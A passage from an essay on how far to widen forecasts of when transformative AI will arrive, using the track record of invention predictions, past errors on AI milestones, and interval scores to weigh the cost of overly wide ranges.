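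Widening forecasts by a factor of 4.1 on a log scale can badly overcorrect. Ord's median is about 12 years away, and his range of 3–100 years would become 15 days to more than 70,000 years. He made his range broad to account for disagreement and past surprises, so a factor estimated from overconfident forecasters would correct a mistake he may not have made.

### Which past forecasts are comparable

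Dated predictions of inventions are closer to AI timelines, because both concern how long something takes to arrive. Fye and her co-authors found that 38–39% of such predictions made up to ten years ahead were accurate to within ±30% of the forecast horizon, compared with 14% of longer-range ones. These hit rates can be turned into a range for a new forecast by assuming that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the forecast date. A hit rate of 38.5% then implies a standard deviation of about 0.61, and 14% implies about 1.76.

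| Median forecast | 80% interval from the invention record | Interval to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.8–8.8 years | 2–10 years, the example above |
| 12 years | 1.3–114 years | 3–100 years, Ord's |

By this standard, neither the 2–10-year range nor Ord's needs much widening, although Ord's could start sooner. An interval of 6–30 years has the same proportions as the 2–10-year range, but it would be far too narrow for someone with a 12-year median.

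These intervals are rough. The jump between the two rows is too sudden to reflect a real change at ten years, and some of the long-range failures were probably events that never happened. If so, the events that did happen were closer to their forecast dates than 1.76 implies, but the interval should also include a substantial chance of "never". The forecasters also may not have meant their dates as medians, and most of the inventions were probably simpler than transformative AI.

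AI's own forecasting record is closer in subject, and its largest errors so far are cases where milestones arrived earlier than expected. Researchers in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a great mathematical problem, and it took about three. LEAP's experts were off by a similar factor on the 8-hour horizon. Both forecasts came from surveys of experts rather than from people who build detailed models of progress, and both milestones were abilities that developers can train and test for directly. *AI 2027*, which was written by people who build such models, predicted somewhat faster progress in 2025 than occurred. The failed early predictions of human-level AI gave dates that were much too soon.

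No single widening factor fits this record, because the errors depend on who is forecasting and what they are forecasting. For expert surveys, the case for widening the interval is strongest at the early end. For modellers who expect transformative AI within a few years, it is strongest at the late end, because the tasks AI has mastered sooner than people expected are not the ones most likely to delay it. Newsroom America reports that models in METR's November tests were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

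For a forecaster with a 4-year median and a range of 2–10 years, a factor between 1 and 2 is therefore easier to defend than the population factors. The invention record supports barely changing the range. But the harder milestone and the chance that the forecaster's model is wrong are reasons to widen it part of the way to 1–25 years.

### The cost of too much width

Widening a forecast until it can hardly miss does not make it a good one. Under the interval score, the range of 2–10 years gets 8 penalty points if it contains the outcome, and the range of 1–25 years gets 24. The range from 3 months to 171 years gets about 171, the same penalty the 2–10-year range would get if transformative AI arrived 26 years from now, 16 years after that range ends.

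| Arrival | Score of 2–10 years | Score of 1–25 years | Score of 3 months–171 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 18 | 24 | 171 |
| In 5 years | 8 | 24 | 171 |
| In 15 years | 58 | 24 | 171 |
| In 30 years | 208 | 74 | 171 |
| In 100 years | 908 | 774 | 171 |

Widening the range from 2–10 to 1–25 years protects against a late arrival with little loss in expected score. Even if AI is sure not to arrive between 10 and 25 years from now, an 11% chance of a later arrival is enough to give the 1–25-year range the better expected score. The widest range needs a larger chance of a very long wait. If AI were certain to arrive in either 5 or 100 years, the widest range would beat the 2–10-year range only if the chance of 100 years were above 18%.

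A very wide range also hides what the forecaster knows. Ord says that "no idea when it will happen" understates the information in his distribution, which makes arrival in the 2030s much more likely than in any decade of the next century. Readers can't infer this from the two ends of the range alone, but he can show it by publishing the full distribution.

Some of what forecasters know about AI comes from trends that have held up well. Past predictions about computing were more accurate than most other technology predictions. According to Cotra, the growth in time horizons from 2019 to January 2026 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The horizon measured in November was about a working week, which is roughly one doubling longer, or less than four months of progress at the current pace. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at the tasks would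 raise measured horizons by 28–47%, which would shift a forecast date by two months at most.

Multiplying the whole range by four would imply that we understand those trends no better than the link between test scores and transformative AI. Forecasts based on the trends have so far been off by months, while the threshold, the abilities that developers can't easily train, and the time employers take to adopt AI could each add years. A forecaster who gives each of these its own range can extend the late end as far as the evidence requires without discarding what is known about the next two years.
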